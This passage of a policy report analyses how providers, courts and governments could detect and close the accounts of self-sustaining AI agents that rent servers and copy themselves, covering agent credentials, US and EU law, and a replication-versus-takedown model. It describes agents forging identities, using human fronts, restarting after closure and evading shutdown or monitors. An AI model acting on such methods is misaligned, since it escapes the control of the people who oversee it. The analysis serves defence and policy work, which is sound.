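Banks are also better placed than most providers to spot an AI agent, because they know their customers' names, often have years of records of how each customer normally behaves, and have a strong financial reason to catch intruders. A company renting out $5 servers has much less information about its customers.

Some financial firms avoid the detection problem by asking customers to declare their agents. Robinhood's accounts for trading agents keep the agent's money separate, limit what it can do and include a kill switch, according to American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*. This works well for customers who have nothing to hide, but it doesn't help the firm detect undeclared agents.

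### Forged documents and faces

To open an account online, a customer often has to submit a photo of an identity document and then a selfie or short video. An agent has no identity document or face of its own, so it can't pass this check without deception. It might present a synthetic identity, which is a nonexistent person made up of invented details or a mix of real and invented ones.

Some synthetic identities almost certainly get through. In November 2024, FinCEN warned US banks that criminals were using AI-generated documents and images to get past identity checks, and said reports of this had increased since 2023. Britain's AI Security Institute later found that models were getting better at passing such checks in simulation. Reliable figures on how often forgeries succeed are scarce, partly because the companies that run the checks also sell them. One of them, Sumsub, announced a tool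 in January 2026 that looks for signs of automation and, in risky cases, checks for a live person on camera. Sumsub claims that this blocks deepfakes, but PYMNTS's report on the tool gives no error rate.

An identity check that sometimes fails can still stop an agent with little money to spare, if repeated attempts to pass it are expensive enough. The agent in the earlier example saves $60 in a month and needs $40 to restart after losing its account. Suppose that one forged identity in 20 passes and each attempt costs $2. The agent would spend an average of $40 on forgeries, raising the cost of restarting to $80, which is more than it has. If one forgery in five passed, it would spend an average of only $10 on them and could carry on. These figures are invented for illustration.

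Better forgery detection does nothing about a front, though.

### Why an accurate test would mostly flag honest customers

Suppose a provider tries to recognize agents by how their accounts behave. It has 10 million accounts, and 100 of them belong to self-sustaining agents. Its test catches 95% of those agents and wrongly flags 1% of the other accounts.

**True flags: 95% × 100 = 95**

**False flags: 1% × 9,999,900 = 99,999**

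Fewer than one flag in 1,000 would be right. The test isn't a bad one, but honest customers outnumber agents by about 100,000 to one, so even a small error rate among them produces far more flags than the agents do. The share of accounts that really belong to agents is called the base rate. In general, if *n* of *N* accounts belong to agents, and the test catches a share *d* of the agents and wrongly flags a share *f* of the rest, then

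**share of flags that are right = (d × n) / (d × n + f × (N − n))**

Catching every agent would barely help, since it would add only five true flags. Lowering the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would help more, but the test would still wrongly flag about 10,000 customers. The result also depends heavily on how common agents are. If 100,000 of the 10 million accounts belonged to agents, the same test would produce 95,000 true flags and 99,000 false ones, so nearly half of the flags would be correct. Nobody knows the real number of agents, but the scarcity of documented cases suggests it's low.

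A provider therefore couldn't close accounts based on the test alone and would need a second stage of checks. For about half of the remaining flags to be right, the second stage would have to clear 99.9% of the flagged honest customers and keep all 95 agents flagged. For nine in ten to be right, it could leave only about one in 9,500 of those honest customers flagged. It would also have to use different evidence. If both stages look for activity at night, the second will flag the same bakeries and hospitals again.

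The most promising second stage is to ask every flagged customer to have a person appear in a live check. Suppose 2% of the honest flagged customers miss the request. The provider asks those customers again a month later, and 2% of them miss that request too.

| Stage | Agents remaining | Honest customers remaining |
|---|---|---|
| All accounts | 100 | 9,999,900 |
| Flagged by the test | 95 | 99,999 |
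| Missed the first request | 95 | About 2,000 |
| Missed the second request | 95 | About 40 |

About 70% of the accounts that the provider finally closed would belong to agents, up from one in 1,000. But the table is optimistic in two ways. People who miss one request are probably more likely to miss the next, because they're ill or traveling or have changed their email address. Some agents also have fronts, and if 60 of the 95 had one who was willing to appear on camera, the provider would close the accounts of 35 agents and 40 honest customers.

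The live checks would also be expensive. At $2 per check, the first round would cost about $200,000, or $2,100 for each agent among the flagged accounts.

Simple facts about an account can make the test more useful. Suppose that 20,000 accounts pay from a self-custody wallet, run continuously and have no verified person on file, and that 80 of the 100 agents are among them. If the provider tested only those accounts, it would get 76 true flags and about 199 false ones. More than a quarter of the flags would be correct, even before any follow-up requests. The provider would miss the other 20 agents, but that might be acceptable because it would avoid testing the other 9.98 million customers.

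### How an agent credential works

If an agent presented an identity credential, the provider wouldn't have to guess whether its customer was an AI agent. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) compares such credentials to an aircraft's tail number, which identifies one particular plane and can be used to look up its maintenance history. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* similarly compares them to license plates.

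A complete scheme could work like this:

1. An issuer verifies the person or company that will answer for the agent. The issuer might be the company that runs the agent, a firm that sells identity checks or a government registry.
2. The issuer creates an identifier for one running copy of the agent and binds it to that person. It can add other facts, such as what the agent may do, how much it may spend, which agent created it and when the credential expires.
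3. The issuer signs the credential with a secret key, so that anyone can detect a later change.
4. The agent presents the credential when it asks a provider for a service.
5. The provider checks the signature. It also checks that the credential belongs to this agent, for example by asking the agent to sign a new message with its own key.
6. The provider checks that nobody has revoked the credential. If the person withdraws permission, the issuer records this and providers stop serving the agent.
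7. If the agent causes harm, the provider gives the identifier to the issuer, which can tell the authorities who is responsible.

The identifier has to refer to one running copy because two copies of the same agent can behave differently. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a report from August 2026, also recommends identifying each copy, so that investigators can tell which of several identical agents did something. Chan and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary, instead of the provider, could hold the person's name and reveal it only when needed, as internet providers do when they identify subscribers for criminal investigations.

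An attacker could alter a genuine credential on its way to the provider, forge one in the issuer's name, or attach a genuine one to a different agent. Encrypted connections protect against alteration, and signatures expose forgeries. Attaching a genuine credential to a different agent is harder to prevent, because an agent can copy its secret key to another machine.

A key proves neither who is operating an agent nor that its program is unchanged. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) describes a working prototype that ties the credential to the operator's biometrics and to the exact program, using a cryptographic proof that the program really ran. The tie to the program would be a useful obstacle to self-modifying agents, because an agent that rewrote its own program would no longer match its credential. The biometric check still proves only that the operator was present during the check.

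### Passing authority from a person to an agent

The banks' problem arose because customers gave agents their passwords. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes an alternative to sharing passwords, based on OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the standards behind buttons such as "Sign in with Google." Under OAuth, a website gives an app a token with limited powers, so the user doesn't have to share a password. A bank could issue an agent its own token, which might let it read transactions but not make payments. The bank would know that an agent was using the account, and the customer could cancel the token without changing the password.

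These standards need some changes before they suit agents. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of the field, warns that developers who use unmodified OAuth tend either to let the agent reuse the customer's own token, which makes agent and customer indistinguishable, or to give it a key with far too much power. The review also finds no production-ready standard for tracing a chain of agents back to the person who authorized the first one. This is a serious gap for agents that copy themselves. Roland Bewick set up Molty21, which launched AuTomek. If AuTomek launched a third agent, that agent's host would have to verify every link in the chain to get back to Bewick.

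*IDs for AI Systems* proposes recording each agent's "ancestors" and "descendants" in its credential. Chan and colleagues concede that users can break the link by starting a new agent and pasting in the old one's history.

Credentials that expire could provide better evidence of who controls an agent than anything a host can observe. Chan and colleagues point out that claims about an agent's future behavior could become outdated the longer it runs, and the same is true of a claim about who controls it. An issuer could make credentials last 30 days and renew them only after a live check with the responsible person. An agent with an absent owner would then lose its credential within 30 days, without any provider having to detect the owner's absence. An owner with accounts at five hosts would also complete one check a month, instead of five if each host ran its own. But an honest owner who missed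 the renewal would lose all five accounts at once.

A personhood credential proves that its holder is a real person without revealing which one. Chan and colleagues cite a 2024 proposal by Adler and others as a way to show that a real person is responsible for an agent while keeping that person's name private. If an issuer gives each person only one credential, and each service accepts it only once, a front can't open 50 accounts at the same host, and an agent would have to recruit 50 people to run 50 copies there.

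A personhood credential doesn't identify an agent, and a purely anonymous one wouldn't help a host reach anyone when the agent caused trouble. For that, the credential would need to come with a way to contact the holder, or an intermediary that could reveal the holder's name. A credential also doesn't prove that the person who obtained it still has any control over the account.

All of these schemes depend on honest issuers. TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy practices, often did none of the checks it claimed to do, and Chan and colleagues cite evidence that sites with its seal were less trustworthy than sites without it. The worst sites had the most to gain from a seal, and self-sustaining agents would have a similar reason to seek out the laxest issuer. A legal duty on providers would therefore need to specify whose credentials count.

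### Refusing customers who show no credential

One objection is that a rogue agent won't present a credential. Chan and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that people could avoid IDs by choosing an AI company that didn't issue them or by running an agent themselves. In their example of an agent that makes scam phone calls, the telephone company would address this by demanding an ID before connecting the call. A cloud host could likewise refuse to rent a server without one.

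Checking for agent credentials works only if the provider checks every customer. If a host demanded credentials only from agents, an agent without one could claim to be human, and the banks' experience suggests that it would often succeed. Each customer would therefore have to show either an agent credential or proof of being a person. The host then wouldn't need to know whether it was dealing with software, because an agent that hid what it was would still need a person to supply the proof. The drawback is that every human customer would also have to prove they are a person.

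Chan and colleagues recommend only limited experiments with IDs, mainly where an agent makes large payments or contacts people. They think services should still admit AI systems without IDs, perhaps with limits on use. They worry that governments could force companies to reveal users, that firms could use IDs to rank customers unfairly, and that people who run their own AI systems could be locked out. These are good reasons not to require an ID for reading a web page, but they are weaker when the customer is buying a server that will run unattended for months, although a person who wants to publish anonymously might disagree.

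To keep independent developers from being locked out, they suggest a service like Let's Encrypt, which automatically gives websites free security certificates. But Let's Encrypt checks that an applicant controls a web address, not who the applicant is. A service for agents that worked the same way would issue credentials to self-sustaining agents as readily as to anyone else. A service that verified a responsible person for each agent would keep more of them out, but somebody would have to pay for the checks.

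People could also lend their credentials. Chan and colleagues think some might hesitate, because the borrower could ruin the credential's reputation. That risk would deter a professional who depends on the credential for work, but it would deter a paid front much less, unless losing the credential also meant losing access to services the front wanted to use. Chan and colleagues also see no easy way to stop people from passing on what they obtain with a credential, as adults do when they buy alcohol for minors. For example, a front could rent a server and give the agent the password.

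Even if rogue agents never showed a credential, the scheme could make them easier to find. Chan and colleagues propose "agent channels," separate entrances for agents that could offer faster access or higher limits than the ordinary website, which would give owners of lawful agents a reason to use them. In the base-rate example, suppose that the 99,999 false flags were all customers with lawful agents and that 90% of them moved to the agent channel. The test would then produce about 10,000 false flags and 95 true ones on the ordinary site, raising the chance that a flagged customer is a rogue agent from less than one in 1,000 to about one in 106. A provider could also close the agent channel during an emergency without shutting out its human customers.

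### Two bills in Congress

Neither of the two main US bills on agent identity would require a provider to refuse an agent without a credential.

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the AI AGENT Act on July 21, 2026. It is mainly a competition bill. It would give people the right to use an agent of their choice on large online platforms, and companies that offer such agents would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) calls this a registry of trusted agents.

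The *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026), a discussion draft released in June, has the most detail on how registration might work. The FTC could let companies register by attesting to their own compliance, and it or an approved certifier would evaluate the registration within 180 days. Platforms would be allowed but not required to deny access to agents from unregistered companies. The draft covers only consumer-facing services with more than 50 million US customers, which would leave out small cloud hosts.

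The draft could make some self-sustaining agents harder to remove. It counts a person who runs an agent for their own use as the agent's provider, so a developer could register and later lose interest. Platforms would still have to give the agent access on fair and nondiscriminatory terms. A platform that refused access on security grounds would have to report its reasons to the FTC and give the agent's provider time to fix the problem, tentatively 14 days. A platform may also cut off an agent when the customer withdraws consent, but a customer who has forgotten about the agent won't withdraw it. A simple fix would be to require customers to renew their consent every year.

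Another provision would help against copying by barring an agent from passing its authority to an agent run by anyone else without the user's specific permission. The FTC could deregister companies whose agents broke this rule. The draft also directs the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal standards agency, to find or develop standards for revocable credentials, verifying an agent's identity and registration, and communicating revocations in real time.

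The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that the bill as introduced doesn't address agents that control a user's browser and deal with a platform "as" the user. The banks found something similar. An agent that already has its owner's password could ignore the registry and log in as before.

Representatives Josh Gottheimer (D-NJ) and Mike Lawler (R-NY) announced the Stop Rogue AI Act, a cybersecurity bill, in September 2026. It would direct NIST to write standards for finding agents on an organization's own network, verifying who built and operates them, monitoring them, and cutting off their access. Gottheimer's office says verification should rest on more than "a vendor's word" (*Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents*, 2026).

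The bill would give NIST a year to write the standards, which would be voluntary for most organizations, though the bill would push federal contractors to meet them, according to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026). IANS, an Indian news agency, quotes Gottheimer as saying that the bill "puts a driver's license on every AI agent operating in this country," which is an exaggeration because a driver's license is compulsory.

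The bill would probably do more against agents that steal computing power than against those that buy it. A hospital that kept a continuous inventory of its agents might notice one it had never installed. A cloud host that followed the same standards would learn about agents on its own systems, but it's less clear that it would have to inspect the servers its customers rent. GoDaddy, which sells domains and web hosting, supports the bill, so at least one large provider sees some value in common standards for agent identity.

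| | AI AGENT Act | Stop Rogue AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Let consumers' agents use large platforms | Help organizations control agents on their networks |
| Who keeps the records | The FTC registers companies that offer agents | Each organization keeps an inventory of its agents |
| NIST's role | Standards for credentials, identity and revocation | Standards for finding, verifying, monitoring and blocking agents |
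| Must a provider refuse an unidentified agent? | No, but large platforms may | No |
| Small cloud hosts | Outside the June draft | Voluntary, unless they contract with the government |

NIST's cybersecurity center had already published a concept paper in February 2026 on how organizations could identify software agents and control what they are allowed to do. Like the two bills, the paper was about agents that somebody has deployed and wants to manage.

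The U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) was referred to the Commerce Committee on the day Warner introduced it, according to its official record. Neither bill appears to have passed either chamber as of December 2026. The sponsors would have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't become law when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

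## Who can order an agent's accounts closed, and how fast?

A provider can usually close an account within days because its contract allows it to. Courts can act almost as quickly, and governments can seize money or put a wallet on a sanctions list. But courts and governments generally need a crime, an injured party or a foreign threat to act, and there may be none if an agent sells honest work and pays its bills. No US law seems to let an official close an account just because nobody is responsible for it.

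| Power | What someone must show | Who can object | A recorded time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's own terms | A breach of contract or a security risk | The customer | One provider says it responds within 24 hours |
| Civil court order | A likely violation of law and irreparable harm | The defendant | One day from complaint to order |
| Criminal seizure warrant | Probable cause | Anyone with a claim to the property, afterwards | Same day |
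| Civil forfeiture | A link to a crime | Anyone who claims the property | Nearly four years, in a contested case |
| Sanctions listing | A foreign interest in the property | The listed person, afterwards | Same day, once listed |
| Treaty request to another country | Whatever the treaty and that country's law demand | Depends on the country | About 10 months on average |

### Closure under the provider's own terms

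Hosting contracts generally let the host suspend a customer who breaks its rules, endangers its systems or exposes it to legal claims. Many also let the host end the contract without a reason if it gives notice, often 30 days. Neither step requires a court order. A customer can complain or sue for breach of contract, but an agent can't sue in its own name, and an owner who has lost interest probably won't bother.

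No-IP gives fixed web names to computers whose internet addresses keep changing. Its marketing manager, Natalie Goguen, said in Krebs on Security (2014) that its abuse department responded to requests within 24 hours. She was defending her company at the time, and a response isn't always a closure, but her claim suggests that an agent would spend most of its time on a server before anyone noticed it, and that the closure would then be quick.

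Hosts can already close an agent's account, but they have little reason to do so while the agent is paying. A legislature could require every hosting contract to say that a living person must control the account. The host could then close an agent's account for breach of contract, without proving that the agent had harmed anyone.

### Court orders like Microsoft's

Microsoft has long used civil lawsuits to take over the domains and servers behind botnets (networks of hijacked computers). Its case page *Amadey-StealC* (2026) gives the dates for a suit over two pieces of malware. Microsoft filed a sealed complaint in Florida on June 10, 2026, and the judge granted a temporary restraining order the next day. According to Shadowserver's *StealC Historical Bot Infection Special Report*, police and companies acted against 326 servers and 142 domains at once between June 15 and 19, although those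 counts include other malware. Microsoft made the case public on June 24 and won a longer-lasting preliminary injunction on July 7.

Microsoft's 2020 suit over a phishing scheme moved at a similar speed. The complaint was dated June 30, and a July 1 order gave US domain registries five business days to act, according to Law360's *Microsoft Sues To Block 'COVID-19 Themed' Phishing Scheme*. Neither timeline includes the investigation before the complaint.

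To get an injunction, the plaintiff has to satisfy a four-part test. In *Google LLC v. Does 1–25* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York applied the test in a case about BadBox 2.0, a botnet of more than ten million devices. Google had to show that it would suffer irreparable harm, that it was likely to win or had at least raised a substantial question, that the balance of hardships favored it, and that an injunction would serve the public interest. It sued under federal laws against computer fraud and racketeering.

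The BadBox order is less strict with hosts than with domain registries. Registries must start transferring the listed domains within three business days, or five if the company that registered a domain doesn't help. For hosts, the order allows Google to serve it on them and *request* their "best efforts" to disable servers, suspend services, keep records that identify the customer, and avoid warning the customer.

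The likely reason is that, under federal rules, an injunction binds only the parties, their agents and anyone in active concert with them. The digital-rights group EFF argued in 2014 that Microsoft had ignored this limit when it obtained an order against registries that had done nothing wrong. In the BadBox case, the court based its commands to registries on the All Writs Act, which lets courts issue orders they need to make their decisions effective. Large hosts would probably cooperate with a request, but a legal duty on providers could remove the doubt by requiring them to comply.

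Defendants can object, but in these cases they usually stay hidden. A restraining order granted without notice lasts at most 14 days unless the court extends it, and the defendant can ask the judge to lift it sooner. In *Microsoft Corporation v. Premier Selling Technologies et al*, the judge ordered that the restraining order become an injunction 14 days after Microsoft served it, unless a defendant showed good reason why it shouldn't. An agent with an absent owner would lose such a case by default.

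If a self-sustaining agent broke into computers, its unknown operator could be sued in the same kind of lawsuit as a "John Doe" defendant. Nobody could bring such a suit over the agent that writes product descriptions, because it hasn't caused anyone a legal injury.

The court can also make later takedowns faster. Microsoft's case list, *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, describes cases in which a court-appointed monitor lets the company take down new infrastructure as it appears. In a case against Chinese hackers, this arrangement lasted from December 2021 to June 2025. A similar one would help against an agent that opens a new account after each closure, since the plaintiff wouldn't have to start again.

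### Warrants, forfeiture and sanctions

A seizure warrant requires probable cause to believe that the property is connected to a crime. A judge decides without hearing from the owner, who can ask for the property back later. On June 7, 2021, a judge approved a warrant to seize 63.7 bitcoin, worth about $2.3 million, from the ransom that Colonial Pipeline had paid hackers a month earlier. The US Justice Department announced the seizure the same day.

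The seizure was possible because the FBI had the wallet's secret key. An agent's self-custody wallet might be easier to seize than a careful criminal's, because the agent must be able to use its key while running on someone else's machine. Police with a warrant could copy the server and look for the key. Encryption that keeps even the host from reading the server's memory would make this much harder.

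Civil forfeiture goes further and gives the government ownership. The government sues the property itself, so it doesn't have to name an owner. It must show that the property is more likely than not connected to a crime. If it doesn't know whom to notify, it can publish a notice on its forfeiture website for 30 days, and anyone with a claim has 60 days from the first day of publication to file it. An agent can't file a claim because it isn't a legal person.

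A contested case takes much longer. In November 2020, the government seized more than 69,000 bitcoin linked to the online drug market Silk Road, and the Supreme Court refused to hear a rival claim in October 2024. The delay wouldn't help an agent, though, because it loses the use of its money at the seizure.

Money that an agent earned honestly isn't subject to forfeiture just because the money has no owner. US states take over unclaimed accounts, typically after three to five years without contact from the owner, but an agent that logs in and pays bills may make the account look active for as long as the agent runs.

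Sanctions take effect quickly, although officials may spend months preparing them. The president can use emergency economic powers to block property in which a foreign person or country has an interest. Once the Treasury lists a name or wallet, US companies must freeze the property immediately. The listed person can petition the Treasury or sue only afterwards. On August 8, 2022, the Treasury listed Tornado Cash, a service for hiding the source of crypto, and Circle, which issues the stablecoin USDC, froze about $75,000 of it the same day.

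That case also suggests a weakness in using sanctions against software with no owner. In November 2024, a federal appeals court held that the Treasury couldn't block Tornado Cash's unchangeable smart contracts because they weren't property, since nobody could own or control them. An agent's wallet is different because whoever has the key controls it. But if an American created and then abandoned the agent, the Treasury might struggle to identify any foreign interest in the money.

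### When the server is in another country

An American court order may not bind a foreign host, so the plaintiff often has to go to court in the host's country as well. Microsoft did this against RedVDS, which rented out cheap, disposable virtual desktops that criminals used for phishing and fraud. Microsoft obtained separate orders in Florida and the UK because a British provider hosted RedVDS's servers, according to Computer Weekly's *Microsoft DCU uses UK courts to hunt down cyber criminals*. The UK case was Microsoft's first major civil action outside the US.

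Police can ask a foreign government for help under a treaty, but a US presidential review group estimated in 2013 that requests to the US took about 10 months on average. Those requests are mostly for evidence, and some countries now have faster arrangements for obtaining it. An agent that starts a new copy every 20 days could start 15 in 10 months, and each copy could start its own copies at the same rate.

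The UK has legislated for a more direct approach. The government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Bill* (2025) proposed a court order to suspend domain names and internet addresses associated with crime. The power over domains covers registries and registrars abroad as well as in Britain, according to *UK Crime and Policing Act* by Nominet, the registry that runs the .uk domain. Voluntary arrangements had worked well in Britain but not always overseas. The act became law on April 29, 2026, but according to DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), only certain provisions took effect on June 29, and it isn't clear that the suspension powers were among them. A foreign registrar could also ignore the order.

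### What European authorities can order

Three EU laws could help against a self-sustaining agent, but none clearly lets an authority order a host to close the agent's account on the grounds that no person is responsible for it.

| EU law | Whom an authority can order | What it can demand | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act | Hosts and other online intermediaries | Action against specified illegal content | A report on the action taken "without undue delay" |
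| e-Evidence Regulation | Hosts and other online services in another EU country | Customer data, or preservation of data | 10 days for data, or 8 hours in an emergency |
| AI Act | Developers, sellers and users of AI systems | Correction, withdrawal or recall of a risky system | At most 15 working days |

The Digital Services Act sets out what an order to a host must contain, but the power to issue one comes from other EU or national law. An agent could prompt such an order by selling counterfeit goods, but probably not by writing product descriptions. The act also forbids governments from requiring providers to monitor all their customers or search generally for illegal activity, so an EU requirement that providers look for agents might need an amendment. Requiring an identity check at sign-up would fit the act more easily, because hosts wouldn't have to monitor what customers do.

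Since August 18, 2026, the e-Evidence Regulation has let authorities in one EU country send a provider in another an order for data without waiting for the second government to pass it on. The order doesn't close accounts, and it requires a criminal case. But investigators could use it to learn within days who rented a server, which might be enough to find an owner who could switch off the agent.

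Under the AI Act, the European Commission can also demand that the developer of a general-purpose model restrict or withdraw it. A host that only rents out a server isn't in the same legal position as a developer, seller or user of AI. If the agent's creator has disappeared, the model's developer may be the only party officials can give orders to under the law, and such an order won't help if the agent runs an open-weight model.

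### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. Lieu wants the bill passed before the current Congress ends on January 3, but it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on November 26, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring notes bipartisan interest in kill switches but expects divided government to make the timing of any AI law uncertain.

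The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers a company that meets three conditions:

- It operates an AI system that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, or a product that incorporates one.
- It offers that technology to others through a programming interface, hosted service or similar route.
- It and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous year.

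The bill would therefore bind the largest model companies, but not a host that only rents out servers. A cloud company that sells access to a frontier model on its own platform might meet all three conditions, but only because of that service. The government would revise the definitions every year, so coverage could change.

Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model, cut off users' access to it or suspend a single account. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) could order any of these steps after finding that a "covered incident" had occurred. Such incidents include interference with a shutdown, concealment from a monitoring system, pursuit of a goal that the system's developer or operator didn't intend, and unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes $100 million in damage.

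This last ground would cover only some self-sustaining agents. If a developer told an agent to earn enough to cover its costs and then lost interest, the agent would still be pursuing an intended goal. If the developer told it to stop and it carried on, DHS would have a much better case. Either way, an order would affect the agent only if it bought model access from a covered company. The example agent runs an open-weight model on a rented server, so DHS would have no covered company to order.

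The bill also excludes incidents that occur during structured testing, and the Hugging Face breach began during such testing. Tom's Hardware reports that an identical breach wouldn't appear to trigger the emergency power.

The bill doesn't give a number of hours for carrying out an order, but defying one could cost a company up to $20 million a day. The company would have 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider, and the order would stay in force meanwhile. If DHS didn't answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. The bill gives no such rights to a customer who loses an account because of an order.

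A government order to a model company can take effect within a day. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The law firm Greenberg Traurig considers the order a first for US export controls. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic cut off every user that evening. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026), Anthropic couldn't exclude only foreign nationals because it couldn't verify customers' nationality in real time. Access returned on July 1.

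Lieu argues that the government needs graduated powers, so that officials can restrict a system first and shut it down only if nothing less will do. Being able to suspend one account would be a large improvement on cutting off everyone. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, said the government was "very unlikely" to be able to use such a law immediately to solve cyber intrusions. He also worried that companies would do no more than meet the government's minimum standard. The Anthropic order is evidence that the government can act quickly, at least where one company controls the model, but Thierer's doubt about speed is justified for agents running open-weight models.

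### How fast does a takedown have to be?

Copies of an agent multiply when the replacement ratio is above 1. If each copy starts new ones at an average rate of *r* a day and faces takedown at an average rate of *d* a day, then

**replacement ratio = r/d**

To find the chance that the agent eventually disappears, let *q* be the chance that one copy and all its descendants die out. The copy's next event is either a takedown, with probability *d*/(*r* + *d*), or the start of a new copy, with probability *r*/(*r* + *d*). A takedown ends the line. A new copy creates two lines, and both must die out, which has probability *q* × *q*. So

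**q = d/(r + d) + [r/(r + d)] × q²**

The solutions are *q* = 1 and *q* = *d*/*r*. If the replacement ratio is 1 or less, the line is certain to die out, and *q* = 1. If the ratio is above 1, the line dies out with probability *d*/*r*. For *n* copies that start independently, the chance that all of their lines die out is

**(d/r)ⁿ**

If each copy starts a new one every 10 days, *r* is 0.1. If takedown takes an average of 5 days, *d* is 0.2 and *r*/*d* is 0.5. If it takes 20 days, *d* is 0.05 and *r*/*d* is 2, and the chance that ten copies all die out is only about one in a thousand.

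| Average time before takedown | Replacement ratio | Chance that ten copies all die out |
|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 0.5 | Certain |
| 10 days | 1 | Certain, but it may take very long |
| 12 days | 1.2 | 16% |
| 15 days | 1.5 | 1.7% |
| 20 days | 2 | 0.1% |

A few days make a great difference near the threshold. The time before takedown is counted from when the copy starts running, so it includes the time someone takes to notice it. In the Amadey-StealC case, five to nine days passed between Microsoft's complaint and the coordinated action. If a plaintiff needed ten days to notice a copy and then five to nine days in court, the total would be 15 to 19 days and the ratio 1.5 to 1.9. A host that also took ten days to notice the copy but closed it within a day would lower the ratio to about 1.1, which is still slightly too high.

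Acting while there are few copies also helps. At a ratio of 2, a single copy has a 50% chance of dying out without special effort, compared with 0.1% for ten.

In the model, both rates stay constant and every copy is equally good at earning money and avoiding detection. In reality, copies that sell the same service would compete for customers, which would lower *r* as the copies multiplied. Providers might also learn to recognize the copies, which would raise *d*. But someone could restart the agent from a backup even after every running copy was gone.

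The most important assumption is that takedowns are independent, meaning that providers learn nothing about the other copies when they take one down. This is often unrealistic, because copies may share a host, a wallet, a model supplier or recognizable code.

### What a coordinated takedown changes

Suppose there are ten copies, the replacement ratio is 2, and several providers act on the same day. Each copy has a 90% chance of being caught, and any that escape go on copying as before. A copy's line ends if the copy is caught, or if it escapes and the line later dies out by chance. The probability of this is 0.9 + (0.1 × 0.5) = 0.95, so the chance that all ten lines end is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Without coordination it was 0.1%.

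However, the agent keeps copying itself while investigators prepare. If they wait two weeks to bring in more hosts, the expected number of copies doubles to about 20. If they catch only 90% of those copies, the chance of ending every line falls to about 38%. Waiting would still be worthwhile if the extra hosts raised the share caught to 99%, because that chance would then be about 90%.

Microsoft argues in *Scaling cybercrime disruption through innovation and AI* (2026) for targeting Amadey and StealC together, because criminals often used the first to get into a computer and the second to steal passwords from it. For an agent, this would mean closing its servers and freezing its wallet at the same time. If the host acts first, the agent can use its savings to restart. If the stablecoin issuer acts first, copies with prepaid servers can keep earning and ask customers to pay into a new wallet.

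### Wrongful closures and the right to appeal

In June 2014, Microsoft tried to stop two botnets by taking control of 23 domains belonging to No-IP. It asked for a court order to do so on June 19, according to CRN's *Timeline Of Events In Microsoft's Malware-Related Seizure of No-IP's Domains*. No-IP learned of the order at 7 a.m. on June 30, when the papers were served at its chief executive's family home.

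Microsoft had planned to block about 18,000 subdomains (web names under those domains) and let all other traffic through. Its systems couldn't handle the traffic, and nearly 5 million legitimate subdomains stopped working. Microsoft started returning the domains two days later and then settled, acknowledging that No-IP hadn't knowingly been involved.

EFF blames the secrecy for much of the damage, because the judge heard only Microsoft's side. Microsoft had argued that the botnet operators would move elsewhere if they were warned. EFF replied that this justified keeping the case secret from the operators but not from No-IP, which could have explained how many innocent customers it had. A court could handle agents the same way, by consulting the host before ordering a closure and forbidding it to warn the customer.

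Microsoft also claimed that No-IP had been negligent, partly because it didn't require users to give their real names, addresses and telephone numbers. EFF objected that no such legal duty existed and that the First Amendment protects anonymity online. The case settled without a ruling on this claim, so it offers little guidance on whether US courts would impose a duty on providers that legislators hadn't imposed.

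Plaintiffs who obtain an injunction usually have to post a bond, which can compensate people the order wrongly harms. Google posted $75,000 in the BadBox case. A bond of that size would come to 1.5 cents for each of No-IP's 5 million subdomains. A provider that closes an account under its own contract normally posts no bond.

Customers therefore need a way to appeal, and usually some warning. But a warning gives the agent more time to earn money and copy itself. The example agent saves $2 a day and needs $40 to restart. If a host finds the agent after 10 days and gives seven days' notice, the agent has only $34 when the account closes and can't restart, whereas 14 days' notice would leave it with $48, which is enough.

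Closing accounts first and hearing appeals later would avoid that problem but could hurt many more honest customers. The behavioral test in the earlier example flagged 99,999 honest customers along with 95 agents. If the host suspended every flagged account and each honest customer needed two days to get back online, those customers would lose about 200,000 days of service. A host should therefore give notice before suspending an account when its only evidence is a suspicious pattern, and suspend at once when it has evidence of an attack or fraud.

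Suspension is also safer than deletion. The host can stop the program but keep the customer's files for 30 days, so an honest customer who was on vacation can recover them. EU law already requires hosts to give reasons when they suspend a customer over illegal content or a breach of the host's terms, if they have the customer's electronic contact details. Online platforms, except small ones, must also offer an internal complaint process, but ordinary cloud hosts don't have to.

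An appeal could also serve as the test of who is in control. A host could restore the server once a person appeared in a live check and accepted responsibility for it. An honest customer could do this in minutes, but an agent that no person controls would have to hire someone to pose as the customer after every suspension, which would make restarting more expensive.

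## Where can enforcement not reach?

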